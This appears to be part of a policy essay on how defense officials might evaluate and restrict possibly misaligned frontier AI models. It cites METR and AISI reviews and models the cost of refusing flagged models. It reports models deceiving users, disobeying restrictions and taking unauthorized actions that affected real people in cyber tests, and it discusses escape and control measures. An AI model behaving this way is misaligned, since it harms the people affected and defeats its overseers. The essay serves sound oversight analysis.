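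OpenAI probably used tests like those in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier that month. Those tests covered whether the earlier model obeyed restrictions and warnings, whether it deceived users about its code or a broken search tool, and how it behaved in realistic work environments. AISI and Apollo Research also ran alignment tests on that model.

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra against its own standard. The company does not appear to have published the model's scores or the scores it needed, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short. Because OpenAI owned the model, it could hold the model back for any reason. It didn't have to prove that the model had a lasting goal, or even that it was more likely than not to do serious harm.

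### METR's review of Anthropic's case

In October, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training.

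They were much more critical of the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict in May on Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development with catastrophic results. METR agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and other outside evidence. But it found that Anthropic's report relied on a staff survey that sampled too few people, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

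The argument that a model is too limited to do much harm is reasonable, but it doesn't address how likely the model is to be misaligned, and it weakens as models improve. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The Pentagon could deploy a new version long before anyone had repeated the review.

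The argument may not apply to military work at all. A model might need exceptional skill to escape from a laboratory or seize control of its systems, but the target ranker needs hardly any to put one vehicle near the bottom of a list, and the munition can already hit a tractor.

### What an official could have seen from outside

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so a defense official could not have tested it in the ordinary way. If OpenAI had released it, a military test team might well have found the same faults. Disobedience and unauthorized actions show up in scenario tests, though attempts to deceive researchers could have been harder to recognize without access to the model's unedited reasoning.

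AISI has shown that a government tester can find such behavior. In the cybersecurity test it disclosed in August, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate for that test could plausibly be from 11 to 35 percent. If the rate had been 1 percent, 43 runs would have had only about a one-in-three chance of showing the behavior even once.

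For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues ran no tests and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic's section on automated research had a similar problem. Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private it called a speed-up above that factor plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). After reading the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

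The Pentagon could ask for the same documents. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic's research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a weaker reason to withhold it from a government buyer, which routinely handles companies' secrets and doesn't compete with them.

Developers have also given outsiders access to their models and systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR could use internal models and read their raw reasoning. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The six also received company hardware and workspace, and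 Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses.

The department would still need people who could judge what they saw. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centers as assessors, including MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers have secure facilities and technical staff. Government agencies would keep the final decision.

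### False alarms and the cost of refusing

In the 1,000-model example, 95 of the 125 flags are false. If the official refuses every flagged model, the armed forces lose one in ten sound models. Program managers who learn that three in four flags are wrong may also start treating every flag as a formality.

How much a customer loses by refusing a model depends on the alternative. Suppose a new model would produce 20 percent more useful work than the current one, and the vendor can deliver a corrected version in six weeks. A customer who waits loses the equivalent of 1.2 weeks of the current model's work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, in November, so a customer who had been waiting for the October launch lost only a few weeks.

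In the B/L rule, the benefit B should be the gain over the best available alternative until a better model arrives, not the whole value of having AI. This makes B smaller than it first appears and lowers the threshold, so a weaker suspicion can justify refusing a routine upgrade.

In a war, a model's benefit might rise tenfold if it were the only tool that could sort incoming missile warnings fast enough. If L were 20B before that increase, the threshold would rise from 5 to 50 percent, and the official should field even the flagged model. But the harm might also rise, since commanders would have less time to check the model's work and more lives would depend on it.

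The replacement may also be no safer. If the official rejects a flagged model and buys one that nobody has audited, the chance of misalignment only falls from 24 percent to the original 5 percent, which is still five times the threshold at L = 100B.

### Restricted use

An official can sometimes avoid choosing between fielding a model and refusing it by limiting what the model does. A good restriction removes much more of the possible harm than of the benefit. Suppose that keeping a model away from weapons, monitoring systems and the open internet reduces the benefit from B to 0.9B and the harm from 100B to 10B. The threshold rises from 1 percent to 9 percent, which makes a cleared model acceptable but still rules out a flagged one.

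OpenAI took this kind of middle course with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how that model behaved.

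The difference makes sense, because many safeguards against hacking are meant to stop users from misusing the model. A restriction on a misaligned model has to work even if the model is trying to get around it, so cutting the model's connection to certain files protects them much better than telling it not to open them.

OpenAI also expands access to its models in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff start to use them, and adding further protections before customers get access. The Pentagon could likewise start a new model on unclassified drafting, where people can easily check its work, and give it access to targeting data only after further tests.

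Restrictions tend to loosen once people find a model useful. An office approved to use a model only for drafting could connect it to a planning system a few months later, just as the military armed drones it had first deployed for surveillance. An approval could name the permitted connections and expire after 90 days or when the vendor changes the model, whichever comes first. The office would then need a new decision before expanding the model's work.
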